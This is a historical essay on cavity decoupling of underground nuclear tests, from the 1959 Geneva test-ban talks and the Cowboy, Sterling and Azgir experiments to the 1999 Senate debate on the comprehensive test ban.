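The scientists never discussed whether anyone could build such a cavity, although the Americans had prepared for the question. In October the AEC had commissioned a study from the Phillips Petroleum Company, because oil companies already stored their products in large underground cavities, and the man responsible for the study spent a week in Geneva helping Latter. The scientists also did not discuss Project Cowboy, the first American cavity experiments, which began on 17 December, the day before the meetings ended. The only measurements before the group were from the small British experiments.

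The delegation mentioned another discouraging result but chose not to stress it. Livermore had hired the Stanford Research Institute to study on-site inspection during Hardtack II, and the institute found that inspectors would have a relatively small chance of recovering radioactive debris from a hidden underground test. The American scientists thought that the Hardtack data and decoupling weakened the control system more than this result did. Most of them considered decoupling a much more serious problem than the Hardtack data because they could see no effective remedy for it.

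The group could not agree on a joint assessment. It produced a short procedural report, an agreed list of improvements to the instruments and techniques, and three separate national statements. The British sided with the Americans except on the magnitude of the explosions and the number of equivalent earthquakes.

Historians differ on whether the Soviet scientists ever accepted the theory as valid. Barth, who worked from the verbatim records, writes that they rejected it as speculation and an act of faith. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet scientists admitted after several meetings that it was theoretically valid, but argued that nobody had shown it could work in practice. Jacobson and Stein give the same account in similar words, so these two sources may not be independent.

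Both versions could be true, because the delegations held informal sessions in the last week, and a concession made there might not appear in the transcripts. Jacobson and Stein interviewed most of the American participants but cite no document for the concession, so it may rest on American memories. Khrushchev's speech of 14 January 1960 makes some kind of concession more plausible. He acknowledged that a country might be able to camouflage some underground explosions, but argued that anyone who broke an agreement would be shamed before the world. In either version, the Soviet scientists refused to accept the theory as a reason to lower the 1958 estimates, and they were right that the practical evidence was thin.

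### Disclosure or obstruction

The Soviets asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend time and money finding ways around it. They had grounds for suspicion, since Teller had asked for evasion schemes to discredit the control system, and his reasons for opposing the treaty went well beyond seismology. Washington had then kept the best scheme to itself for most of a year. Jacobson and Stein add that American opponents of a comprehensive ban could welcome the working group as a chance to embarrass the Soviets, expecting a disagreement that would justify settling for a more limited ban or ending the talks.

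But anyone who designs a monitoring system has to look for ways to defeat it, as Brown and Bethe had done in 1958. In Washington, supporters of a ban also wanted the meeting, because they hoped it would produce technical answers. The American scientists had instructions to update the estimates, look for improvements and agree on criteria for inspections, and Barth found no instruction to emphasise disagreement. Concealing the cavity theory would also have carried the risk that Western diplomats described when the Soviets complained about the Hardtack data. They said that if they suppressed the information and it came out, they could not defend themselves before Congress or Parliament.

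Both readings are right about some of the people involved. Teller was trying to stop a treaty, while Killian and Bethe were trying to find out whether one could work. Latter is harder to place because he opposed a ban but discovered one of the more significant improvements to the control system during the Geneva meetings. The Americans presented it immediately, at the next-to-last meeting. Teller's motives are not evidence against the calculation, which Bethe had good reason to reject if he could.

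### The threshold of magnitude 4.75

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban only the tests it thought it could monitor. These were tests in the atmosphere, under water, in space as far out as effective controls could reach, and underground if they produced a signal of magnitude 4.75 or more. American experts thought this magnitude corresponded to a tamped explosion of 19 or 20 kt. Inspectors would visit a fraction of the unidentified events above the threshold, and the Americans expected about twenty visits a year in the Soviet Union. Joint research would gradually lower the threshold.

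The idea of a threshold was older than the worry about cavities. A paper by the President's Science Advisory Committee, included in the State Department record of December 1958, discussed the options that followed from the Hardtack data. A 20 kt threshold would carry little risk of violations, but it would allow substantial weapons development and give little reason for inspections. A 1 kt threshold would restrict weapons development much more and justify very extensive inspection, but it would be far easier to violate. The 1960 proposal was close to the 20 kt option.

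The proposed treaty's threshold for underground tests applied to the seismic signal, so a country could have legally tested a bigger weapon by decoupling the explosion enough to keep it below magnitude 4.75. With R-348's decoupling factor of 300, and either of the formulas American seismologists used to estimate magnitude, a 100 kt explosion in a large enough salt cavity would have registered at roughly magnitude 3.

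The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, immediately asked whether tests below the threshold would remain legal. When he heard that they would, he called the proposal an invitation to renew the arms race. On 19 March he accepted the threshold on condition that all three countries also stopped testing below it while the research went on. He suggested that this moratorium last four or five years, and he did not want it to lapse automatically if the research failed.

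Opponents in Washington objected to this condition because a moratorium would cover exactly the explosions that nobody could check. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said that the Soviet offer "has the appearance of a phony". The reaction alarmed Macmillan so much that he arranged to fly to the United States.

By the time Macmillan arrived, Eisenhower's officials had already recommended a conditional acceptance. James Douglas, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, argued that having international inspectors in the Soviet Union was worth more than anything the United States could gain from further tests. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, pointed out that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and would benefit from a freeze. McCone opposed the recommendation, but Eisenhower approved it. On 29 March he and Macmillan announced that once the three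 powers had signed a treaty and arranged the research, they would voluntarily stop testing below the threshold for an agreed period. This moratorium would be unpoliced, and it covered tests that could be hidden in the big hole Eisenhower's scientists had presented in Geneva three months earlier.

The threshold would also have restricted the Soviet Union more than anyone realised, because the same explosion produces a stronger signal at the main Soviet test site than in Nevada. Richards and Zavales point to an early hint of this from 3 March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a 5 kt explosion under Rainier's conditions. Latter did not accept the report because it gave no confirming details, but Richards and Zavales think the comparison was about right.

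### The hearings of April 1960

Two subcommittees of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held four days of public hearings, starting on 19 April. Most of the scientists who had worked on the negotiations testified, and the hearings were the first thorough public examination of the big hole. Teller regarded decoupling as a grave weakness in the control system and thought an effective countermeasure unlikely. Bethe questioned whether decoupling was practical, particularly for explosions of tens of kilotons, and expected scientists to overcome the problem it posed for the control system. They agreed that the Geneva system's limit without decoupling was roughly 19 kt.

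Bethe also thought that a network with better instruments and some 600 control posts in the Soviet Union might detect even a decoupled explosion of 20 kt. The actual plan was for about 21 posts.

The earthquake problem looked much easier to reduce. Richard Latter calculated that with 21 Soviet posts, and others only in the United States and Britain, the network would leave 53 Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 unidentified each year. Inspecting 30 per cent of them would mean 16 visits. Four more posts in the right places would cut the unidentified earthquakes to 20 and the visits to six. Closing the gap that decoupling had opened would take 600 posts, almost thirty times the planned number, and it is hard to imagine the Soviet government agreeing to that.

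The hearings also damaged the case for inspections. After testimony about how hard it would be to find evidence at a suspected site, a number of congressmen concluded that an inspection had almost no chance of proving a violation. Jacobson and Stein thought this was a bad sign for Senate approval of a comprehensive ban.

### The experiments the Soviets would not allow

In May 1960 scientists from the three countries met in Geneva to plan the research on which the moratorium depended. The American programme included about 11 nuclear and chemical explosions, some to test Latter's theory. The programme was close to what Killian had proposed.

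Sadovsky, who now led the Soviet delegation, said that there would be no decoupling experiments in the Soviet Union. Jacobson and Stein describe his reasons as openly political and his tone as almost apologetic. The Soviets also objected to American plans for low-yield nuclear explosions, which they suspected the United States would use to develop small battlefield weapons. The suspicion had some basis, since Richards and Zavales report that the US Defense Department planned to combine the supposedly seismic experiments with studies of weapons effects. The Soviets demanded the right to examine the devices and veto particular shots, and Tsarapkin later made clear that he would not allow decoupled ones.

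Jacobson and Stein suggest another reason for the Soviet position. Moscow could not accept experiments that might prove some explosions impossible to monitor. This seems likely, since a successful test of the big hole would have given Teller the evidence he lacked, and the Soviets had little to gain from helping to produce it. Killian had expected that a refusal would strengthen the American case, but it also left both sides without the facts he thought they needed.

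By then the wider negotiation was falling apart. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and a summit in Paris collapsed over it in mid-May. On 27 May Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union saw no need for experiments on its own territory. The conference met until January 1962 but made little further progress.

### The treaty of 1963

The Soviet Union openly resumed testing in the atmosphere on 1 September 1961, much as Scoville had predicted it would if it wanted to end a moratorium. The United States followed with an underground test two weeks later. Over the next year, the United States nevertheless relaxed its position on monitoring. Research had improved the instruments, and better records had sharply reduced the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes. President Kennedy's administration dropped the threshold, and on 27 August 1962 it offered one draft treaty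 that banned all tests and required a quota of inspections, and another that excluded underground tests and needed no control system.

A panel under Paul Nitze, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, estimated that the monitoring system for the first draft would detect tests down to 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff and 10 to 20 kt in alluvium. The Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design by testing below these limits. These estimates did not depend on decoupling, so a tester willing to risk a visible crater could hide a sizeable explosion in loose alluvium without digging a cavity.

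After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two sides came closest to agreement on inspections. Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 a year in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. The Americans thought seven automatic seismic stations there might suffice, and the Soviets accepted three. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken a seismic signal by a factor of 200. By then the Senate seemed unlikely to approve a comprehensive treaty even if the negotiators agreed on a number of inspections.

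On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests, and dropped his demand for an accompanying underground moratorium. American negotiators in Moscow made one more attempt at a comprehensive treaty and gave up after a few days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments completed on 25 July, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It contained no provisions for verification, because each country could monitor these tests from outside the other's territory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept testing extensively underground. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. In the three decades after the comprehensive talks failed, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

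### How much the big hole mattered

Decoupling was probably not the main reason the treaty left out underground tests. Senator Albert Gore proposed a partial ban in November 1958, and the following month the AEC recommended, in a letter in the State Department papers, that negotiators begin with atmospheric tests. Latter's theory had not yet reached the President's advisers. Eisenhower and Kennedy each later offered to stop underground tests that a cavity might hide, Eisenhower through a moratorium and Kennedy through a treaty.

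The final disagreement was about inspections, but more inspections would have done little to solve the cavity problem. Inspectors go where seismometers have recorded something suspicious. If a cavity muffled an explosion enough for the network to miss it, inspectors would have no site to visit, whether the quota was three or ten. The Americans wanted inspections mainly because there were earthquakes they could not identify, while the Soviets resisted them because they feared what inspectors would see. This conflict accounts for most of the deadlock, and it would have existed even if Latter had never proposed the cavity.

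The theory made a compromise harder to defend in Washington. It persuaded scientists who wanted a ban, including Bethe, that the Geneva system had a serious gap. It also gave opponents an argument they could keep using even as estimates of the number of unidentified earthquakes fell. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved the comprehensive treaty offered in 1962 and 1963 if the Soviets had accepted it. Decoupling was one reason for that doubt, along with distrust of the Soviet Union, scepticism about inspections and the wish to go on developing weapons. The record does not show how many senators it would have turned against the treaty.

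With underground testing still legal, the United States no longer needed Soviet consent to fire a nuclear device in a cavity and measure the signal.

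## Testing the theory, 1959 to 1976

By 1963 American scientists had tested cavity decoupling with chemical explosives, which the moratorium on nuclear tests had never covered. They were also preparing a salt dome in Mississippi for the nuclear test that the Panel on Seismic Improvement had asked for in 1959.

### Project Cowboy

Livermore designed the chemical test, Project Cowboy, in the early summer of 1959 and carried it out about 800 feet (240 m) down in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. It used two spherical cavities, 12 and 30 feet (3.7 and 9.1 m) across. The Sandia Corporation, which ran another of the AEC's weapons laboratories, installed most of the instruments near the explosions. Sandia's report, *Particle Motions Near Explosions in Halite* (Murphey 1960), lists 17 shots, from 17 December 1959 to 4 March 1960.

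Eight of the charges went off in the cavities and nine in tightly packed, or tamped, holes. All were made of TNT pellets and weighed between 20 and 1,902 pounds (9 to 863 kg). For a cavity shot, the team placed a spherical charge at the centre and pumped out about 95 per cent of the air. On several nights it fired a tamped charge of almost the same weight an hour later. Because both shots were in the same salt and used nearly equal charges, analysts could divide one signal by the other with little correction.

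Herbst, Werth and Springer (1961), in *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, relied mainly on seismometers about 14,000 and 22,000 feet (4.3 and 6.7 km) away, at frequencies of 10 to 30 hertz, which are still low for such small charges. The table compares their decoupling factors with two other estimates. The pressures are based on Heusinkveld's calculations.

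| Cavity and charge | Average gas pressure ÷ pressure of overlying rock | Latter | Herbst and colleagues | Adams and Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ft, up to 954 lb | up to 0.17 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 ft, 929 lb | 2.6 | 30 | 30 | not given |
| 12 ft, 1,902 lb | 5.4 | about 15 | 10 | 20 |

All of these factors compare explosions in salt with other explosions in salt, so they should be checked against the predicted factor of 132, not 300. The theory did well by that standard, since the signal fell by a factor of about 100 in the larger cavity, where the walls stayed elastic.

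Murphey reached a similar result from gauges much closer to the shots, where the effect looked far smaller. When the team fired about 1,000 pounds in the 30-foot cavity, the peak velocity of the salt 365 feet away was only 7.5 times lower than in the tamped shot, and the peak displacement 30 times lower. Neither ratio is the decoupling factor, because peak motions close to an explosion contain a lot of high-frequency energy. To estimate the low-frequency ratio, he treated each explosion as a pressure p acting on a sphere of radius a. Peak velocity is then proportional to pa, peak displacement to pa² and low-frequency displacement to pa³, so that

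low-frequency ratio = (displacement ratio)² ÷ (velocity ratio) = 30² ÷ 7.5 = 120.

The method is rough. For the 500-pound pair, the estimate fell from 138 with gauges 80 feet away to 72 with gauges 370 feet away. Murphey settled on a range of 40 to 100.

### Holes that are too small

Theorists had not settled whether decoupling would vanish as soon as the cavity wall stopped being elastic. The two big charges in the 12-foot cavity showed that it did not. According to Latter, the 929-pound charge exceeded the elastic limit about fifteenfold but reduced decoupling by only a factor of four. The cavity survived well enough for the team to use it again a week later for the largest charge of the series.

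The explosions did damage the wall, though. Heusinkveld reports that later excavation around this cavity uncovered carbon-filled cracks at least a foot long and several fractures 7 to 9 feet deep, more than the cavity's radius. The largest charge also broke the steel plug sealing the entrance.

Cowboy also seems not to have tested pressures near the Latter criterion, which allows an average gas pressure of half that of the overlying rock. Scaling Heusinkveld's pressures to the smaller charges suggests that no shot produced an average pressure between about 0.3 and 2.6 times that of the rock. The experiment showed strong muffling well below the limit and weaker muffling well above it, but not the pressure at which muffling began to weaken.

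Less than two weeks after the last shot, Latter nevertheless told a conference on inspection in Monterey, California, that a violator did not need to build in a large margin of safety. A 20 kt device could go off in a cavity meant for only 1 or 2 kt, he said, and the Geneva system would not detect it. He added that cavities of this size already existed. If he was right, the cost of digging was no longer much of an obstacle.

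The largest Cowboy charge weighed less than a ton, so this was an extrapolation by a factor of more than 20,000, and later work casts doubt on it. Scaled down to 1 kt by the cube root of the yield, Latter's undersized hole has a radius of 10 to 12 m. *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt* (1994), a simulation study, found that the decoupling factor at 10 m would be below 3, even for a nuclear device. Latter had expected a factor of at least 35 compared with a tamped shot in tuff. A tamped shot produces a weaker signal in salt than in tuff, so the 1994 figure corresponds to less than 9 on his scale.

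### Why TNT could not settle the matter

Murphey thought that Cowboy had "definitely" proved decoupling for chemical explosives, but that only nuclear explosions could show the decoupling factor for nuclear ones. He gave two reasons. A tamped nuclear explosion starts at a far higher pressure than a chemical one, and the starting pressure rises with the yield, so experimenters cannot scale results up from small charges in the usual way. Inside a cavity, the pressure on the wall also rises and falls differently in nuclear and chemical explosions.

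Pressure measurements at the cavity wall illustrated the second problem. The simple theory assumes that the gas pressure jumps to a steady value. After the 954-pound shot in the 30-foot cavity, the pressure on the wall peaked at about 900 pounds per square inch (6.2 MPa), then swung up and down as the gas sloshed across the cavity. A tenth of a second later it had dropped to 92 pounds per square inch. TNT's heavy combustion products slowed these swings to about the cavity's natural frequency. Latter argued that a nuclear explosion would produce much briefer spikes, which would affect the rock less, and that Cowboy therefore gave a lower limit on decoupling for overdriven nuclear shots.

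In Heusinkveld's calculations, a tamped 1 kt chemical explosion in salt produced about twice the low-frequency signal of a tamped nuclear one. This stronger comparison signal inflates a decoupling factor measured with TNT, while the slow pressure swings reduce it.

While negotiators in Geneva argued over a joint programme, Soviet scientists were doing similar work of their own, which Sadovsky had refused to include in it. In the summer of 1960 the Soviet scientists set off chemical charges in cavities in a mine in Kirghizia. One ton of explosive in a limestone cavity 2.88 m in radius gave a decoupling factor of about 25.

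### Salmon and Sterling

The United States tested the theory with two nuclear explosions in the Tatum salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. On 22 October 1964 it fired Salmon, a tamped device of 5.3 kt, at a depth of 828 m. The explosion left a cavity about 22 m in radius, which shrank to about 17 m within six months as the salt crept inward. On 3 December 1966 a second device, Sterling, was fired at the centre of this cavity. Its yield was about 0.38 kt, although the early reports used 0.35 kt.

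Reynolds Electrical and Engineering Co.'s *Project Sterling. Project manager's report* says the official aims were to measure the decoupling factor at different frequencies, check the accuracy of the scientists' calculations and identify the problems of reusing a cavity. The aims did not include testing whether a monitoring network would miss an unannounced explosion.

Using the Salmon cavity for Sterling saved the work of digging one, but it made the result harder to predict because Salmon had damaged the surrounding salt. Davis (1968), in *Analysis of Ground Motion and Containment, Sterling Event*, records that Livermore expected a decoupling factor between 20 and 160, depending on the extent of the damage. Almost any plausible result would have fitted this forecast, so Sterling was more a measurement than a severe test of the theory.

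The cavity was also slightly too small by the Latter criterion, which limits the average gas pressure to half the pressure in the surrounding rock. The rock pressure was 18.1 MPa, so the limit was about 9 MPa. Heusinkveld calculated a gas pressure of 17 MPa, and the National Research Council's lower estimate of cavity pressures implies about 12 MPa for Sterling, both above the limit.

### Where the factor of 70 comes from

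Nobody fired a tamped 0.38 kt device at the site, so Sterling, unlike the cavity shots in Cowboy, had no direct tamped counterpart. *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) describes a comparison shot of about two tons of chemical explosive in a nearby hole, but the main comparison was with Salmon.

The Salmon and Sterling nuclear explosions took place at the same spot, so their waves passed through almost the same rock on the way to a given station. The rock affected both signals alike, and its effect cancels when analysts divide one record by the other. The remaining ratio reflects the difference between the two sources. To turn it into a decoupling factor, analysts had to estimate how strong Salmon's signal would have been if its yield had been as small as Sterling's.

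In 1968 Donald Springer and colleagues obtained a decoupling factor of 72, the origin of the figure of about 70 in the later debate. Salmon had about 14 times the yield of Sterling, so if amplitude is proportional to yield, a factor of 72 means that Sterling's low-frequency signal was roughly 1,000 times weaker than Salmon's. The yield correction accounts for a sizeable part of the difference between the records, and an error in it would cause a proportional error in the decoupling factor.

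Denny and Goodman (1990), in *A case study of the seismic source function*, reanalyzed the data, including records from the five seismic stations that had recorded both explosions, and confirmed the decoupling factor of 72. Marvin Denny had been one of Springer's co-authors, so the check was not independent. But he and Goodman did overturn other parts of the original work. For example, they halved the earlier estimate of Salmon's source strength.

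The figure of 72, like Cowboy's 100 and the theory's 132, compares a cavity explosion in salt with a tamped explosion in salt. Using Latter's estimate of the difference between salt and tuff, Sterling's signal would have been about 145 to 215 times weaker than that of an equal tamped explosion in Nevada tuff. By either comparison, the nuclear test produced a good deal less muffling than the 1959 calculation had predicted, and no nuclear measurement supported the figure of 300.

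### How the factor varied

A single number hides a strong dependence on frequency. Davis used two stations, 17.8 and 31.7 km from the explosions, where identical instruments had recorded both. He filtered the records into 15 narrow frequency bands, scaled Salmon's signal down to Sterling's yield in each band and took the ratios. The averages for the two stations in some of these bands are:

| Frequency (hertz) | Vertical motion | Horizontal motion |
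|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 81 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 87 | 58 |
| 1.0 | 150 | 102 |
| 3.4 | 235 | 231 |
| 8.4 | 96 | 117 |
| 15.5 | 21 | 33 |
| 29 | 14 | 15 |

Below 1 hertz, the averages lie on either side of 72. They rise to about 200 between 2 and 5 hertz and drop to about 15 at 29 hertz. Anyone who wanted a larger or smaller number for Sterling could choose a different frequency and get one without making a mistake.

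Individual records varied much more than the averages. At 0.41 hertz, where Sterling's signal was very weak, factors from single instruments ranged from 20 to 189. The low-frequency factor is the one theorists define and politicians quote, but it was among the hardest to measure. Heusinkveld took a low-frequency value of about 54 from another published curve, which is a reasonable reading of the same experiment.

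The theory predicts the fall at high frequencies, but the peak between 2 and 5 hertz needs further explanation. J. R. Murphy, who contributed a section to Davis's report, showed that a peak of this shape appears if the pressure around the tamped explosion rises and then dies away, but not if it jumps to a fixed level and stays there, as the simplest version of the theory assumes. He did not try to use realistic pressures, so his calculation supports the shape of the curve but not its height.

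The measured reduction also grew with distance. At the nearest instruments, about 2 km away, peak velocities were only about 20 times lower than Davis would have expected from a tamped shot. At the most distant stations, they were about 120 times lower. Near the explosion, most of the peak motion was at 20 to 80 hertz, where decoupling was weak. The reduction grew because the ground absorbed these frequencies over the next 30 km, leaving the lower-frequency waves that the cavity had reduced most.

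### Why the recorded signal was stronger than calculated

The salt was difficult to model in the calculations of the 1960s and 1970s. Heusinkveld started with the shear strength measured in laboratory samples, which gave way under sideways forces above 32.6 MPa, but he had to lower it to 8 MPa to reproduce the ground motion from Salmon. Large bodies of rock are often weaker than small samples because they contain more flaws.

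He then used the 8 MPa salt to calculate a low-frequency decoupling factor for Sterling and got 108, twice the measured value of about 54, so the real signal was stronger than the calculated one. His model also overestimated decoupling for the overdriven Cowboy shots. It gave factors of 82 for the 929-pound charge and 42 for the 1,902-pound charge, but the factors measured from seismic records were about 20 and 10.

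Heusinkveld thought that the salt next to the cavities had weakened before these explosions. Opening a cavity removes support from the surrounding salt, which then flows inward until the stresses balance. At the Mississippi site, the Salmon explosion had also sent a shock through the salt. A survey in a hole about 30 m from the Salmon shot showed that sound waves travelled appreciably more slowly near the explosion than elsewhere in the salt, a sign that its properties had changed. Weak salt deforms permanently over a larger region, which adds to the low-frequency signal.

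When he halved the strength again, to 4 MPa, the calculated factor fell to 65 for Sterling and to 35 and 9 for the two Cowboy shots. These values are much closer to the measurements, but he had chosen 4 MPa partly because it seemed necessary to match them. He also had to apply that strength to all the salt, although he expected the weakening to fade with distance from the wall.

For Cowboy, he found that swings in the gas pressure were a second cause. Calculations that assumed a steady pressure on the wall gave only about a third of the measured movement in the salt around the larger cavity. Calculations that used the real, swinging pressure agreed quite well with the gauges. In Sterling, the swings were much faster than the cavity's natural vibration and made little difference to the movement. Latter had been right that nuclear and chemical explosions would differ in this respect.

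Scaled to 1 kt, the cavity for the largest Cowboy charge had a radius of about 23 m, almost the same as Sterling's. But the decoupling factor was about 10 for that charge and 72 for Sterling. Although the Cowboy cavity was shallower, with less rock pressing on it, the 1994 simulations suggest that much of the difference came from using chemical rather than nuclear explosives. In those simulations, at a scaled radius of 20 m, the maximum factor for chemical explosives was about a quarter of that for nuclear ones.

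The same simulations suggest that a much larger cavity than Sterling's would decouple better, with a maximum factor near 200. Reaching that factor would require a scaled radius of more than 40 m, or over 260,000 cubic metres of cavity per kiloton, nearly four times what Latter's group had specified. Denny and Goodman, however, concluded that full decoupling in a cavity made by an explosion would give a factor only slightly higher than 72. No later nuclear test in a larger salt cavity has resolved this disagreement.

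### The corner frequency that was four times too low

The first analysis of Sterling put the corner frequency, above which the signal falls off, near 10 hertz. In the simplest theory, the corner frequency for a cavity that behaves elastically is the speed of sound in the rock divided by 2π times the cavity's radius, or about 41 hertz for a speed of 4,357 m per second and a radius of 17 m. The discrepancy encouraged people to think the cavity had failed to stay elastic.

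A corner frequency four times too low implies a source four times too large, so Sterling seemed to have damaged the salt out to nearly 70 m from its centre. Such an explosion would have been badly overdriven, and its decoupling factor of 72 would have been a poor guide to what a proper cavity could achieve.

Glenn and colleagues (1987), in *Sterling revisited*, concluded that the discrepancy arose because the original analysts had not properly allowed for background noise in the records. A fresh analysis of measurements from instruments in the salt near the explosion showed "near perfect agreement with theory". Denny and Goodman extended this work and agreed that the cavity had responded much as expected. Their estimate of Sterling's source resembled one that Patterson (1966), in *Nuclear decoupling, full and partial*, had calculated before the test for slightly weakened salt.

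The correction helped both sides of the argument about a test ban. It made Sterling a better demonstration of decoupling, because the cavity had worked almost as designed. But it also meant that Sterling was easier for nearby stations to detect at high frequencies than the published analysis had suggested for twenty years.

### Azgir

The Soviet Union ran the other nuclear experiment in a salt dome at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* (1993) dates the tamped explosion to 22 December 1971 and the one in its cavity to 29 March 1976, both at a depth of 987 m. The usual estimates are yields of 64 kt for the first and about 8 kt for the second, and a cavity radius of about 36 m. Western scientists did not have the data to compare with Sterling until the early 1990s.

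The second explosion had about twenty times the yield of Sterling, which made it closer to a test a weapons designer might want to hide, but the cavity muffled its seismic signal much less effectively. The apparent decoupling factor was roughly 12 to 15, about a quarter of what analysts expected from the American results. Both nearby and distant stations recorded the explosion.

The cavity was too small to decouple the explosion fully. The gas pressure formula used by Latter's contemporaries gives an average of about 34 MPa for 8 kt in a cavity of this size, while the overlying salt exerts about 21 MPa. The gas pressure is more than three times the limit in the Latter criterion. The wall must have yielded, so Azgir counts as partial decoupling, and its low decoupling factor does not contradict the theory of full decoupling.

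Cavity size does not fully explain the Azgir result, because the analysts had allowed for it in their prediction. *Modeling of Tamped and Decoupled Explosions in Salt* (1993) found that a computer model could reproduce Salmon and Sterling without any damage to the cavity wall, but could reproduce Azgir only when damage was added. The results then agreed with the Soviet data and with the smaller decoupling factors from Cowboy, but nobody could explain why the wall would have been damaged at Azgir and not in Mississippi.

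Heusinkveld had also needed weakened salt to explain Sterling. Two models could therefore match the same American explosion with different assumptions about the cavity wall, which makes it hard to trust either for an untested cavity. *Differences in seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosives* reports simulations that agree well with Cowboy and with both nuclear pairs, which is encouraging, but the modellers already knew the results. Someone planning a secret test would have to know the wall's strength in advance, and the difference between the forecast and the result at Azgir suggests that a mistake could raise the signal fourfold.

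### The explosion that made the hole

Both nuclear experiments took place in salt, so they provided no direct evidence about harder, more fractured rock. They also did not test the step that Latter's critics had doubted most, excavating a large cavity in secret, because an earlier nuclear explosion had made each cavity.

Making a cavity with a nuclear explosion is cheap but hard to conceal. Salmon was about 14 times as powerful as Sterling, the explosion later set off in its cavity, and seismologists recorded Salmon at great distances. If the same proportion held for larger devices, a tester who wanted to muffle a 10 kt explosion as effectively as Sterling was muffled would first have to set off a tamped explosion of about 140 kt. Under a comprehensive ban, that first explosion would be a violation, and it would show monitors where to listen for the next one. A country that had made such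 cavities before a ban took effect could reuse them, but other governments would probably know where they were.

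## Decoupling in the Senate's rejection of the test ban, 1977 to 1999

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, but the American position on inspections did not change. A text in the Congressional Record of 1973 complained that it had been the same for ten years, even though seismologists could now identify explosions "to a degree unknown five years ago".

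Claims about how much a cavity could muffle an explosion had also shrunk. In the Sterling test, the decoupling factor was about 70 rather than the 300 claimed earlier. In 1960 Teller and Latter had told Congress that a heat absorber such as carbon inside the cavity could raise the factor to 2,000, but very small nuclear explosions in Nevada showed no such gain. Lynn Sykes (2000), a Columbia University seismologist, recounts this in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification*. He had been on the American team that negotiated a 150 kt limit on underground tests in 1974.

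I suspect the decoupling argument survived in part because no measurement could refute it. Seismologists' count of earthquakes kept falling, but they had no way to count the holes that a future cheater might dig. Decoupling came up again when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a comprehensive ban between 1977 and 1980, but the talks ended without a treaty. Later experiments added little. In 1985 the United States fired Millyard, a 0.02 kt device, in a cavity in soft rock.

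### The Statue of Liberty in a salt dome

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, published *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. Its executive summary treats detection, identification and evasion as separate problems, then discusses the smallest explosion that monitors could hope to catch.

The OTA study's lasting contribution on decoupled yields was an illustration of the cavity size a tester would need. Fully decoupling a 5 kt explosion in salt at a depth of 820 m would require a spherical cavity at least 43 m in radius, big enough for the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal. This estimate was, if anything, favorable to the tester, since the rule that Latter's group used in 1959 gives a radius of about 47 m.

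The OTA's picture made a 5 kt test look absurdly difficult, but people who disagreed used the same comparison to argue the opposite. In 1993 William Leith of the US Geological Survey circulated a chart called the "Liberty Scale", which measured large underground spaces around the world in multiples of the OTA's cavity. Some cavities in hard rock were three Liberties, apparently enough for a 15 kt test.

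Sykes used the same data and got 1.5 kt. Of the ten large hard-rock cavities that Leith and a colleague had listed, five were far too shallow to contain a nuclear explosion, including an underground skating rink in Norway, and two had no recorded depth. The other three, dug for hydroelectric power, lay less than 350 m down. They were also long and narrow, so the shock wave would hit the nearest walls hard and might open cracks that let radioactive gas escape. The chart also included a cave in Sarawak that is open to the air.

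Larry Turnbull, chief scientist of the intelligence community's Arms Control Intelligence Staff, used the chart in an unclassified talk on evasion. He also showed a list of "known evasively conducted" nuclear explosions in mines. The list had two Soviet entries, one fired to break up ore and the other to suppress methane in a coal mine. Neither was a decoupled test. In 1999 Turnbull's judgement that decoupling was "credible" for many countries was raised on the Senate floor.

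### Thirteen days

President Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997. It bans nuclear explosions of any size, so senators called it a "zero-yield" treaty. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, on missile defence and climate change. The Congressional Research Service (2001) notes that the Senate might have rejected both.

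In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to Helms asking for hearings on the treaty, without success. They wanted it ratified before a conference that October on bringing it into force, because only countries that had ratified it could take full part. In September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota promised to obstruct Senate business until the treaty came to a vote.

On 30 September Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, offered the Democrats the vote they wanted and proposed holding it on 7 October. They refused that date, and Helms said he was "absolutely astonished". The two sides then agreed to 14 hours of debate, with a vote on 12 or 13 October.

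The Democrats did not know how well their opponents had prepared. According to Sykes, Senators Jon Kyl and Paul Coverdell and their staffs had spent months compiling briefing books against the treaty, and one of Helms's aides had worked on nothing else for two years. They showed the material only to senators who were likely to vote no.

### From 1 kiloton to 70

Kyl, an Arizona Republican, opened the case against the treaty on 8 October. He began with the reliability of American weapons and turned to decoupling late in the speech (Congressional Record, 1999). He said a decoupled 1,000-ton test would produce the same signal as a 14-ton test without decoupling, well below the threshold of detection. He called the technique "technologically simple" and thought it quite possible that Russia and China had used it during the previous seven years. A few paragraphs later he described evasive techniques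 as expensive and complex, though no more so than designing a weapon.

His figure of 14 tons comes from the shortcut of dividing the yield by 70, so Kyl slightly understated his own case.

Wayne Allard of Colorado delivered nearly the same passage later that day, in stronger terms. Kyl had doubted that anyone could reliably detect such a test, and Allard said that no known technology could. Allard changed Kyl's "quite possible" to "quite likely". Helms and Richard Lugar of Indiana also used the same sentence to say that the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons. The briefing books are the most likely common source, although the debate itself does not prove it.

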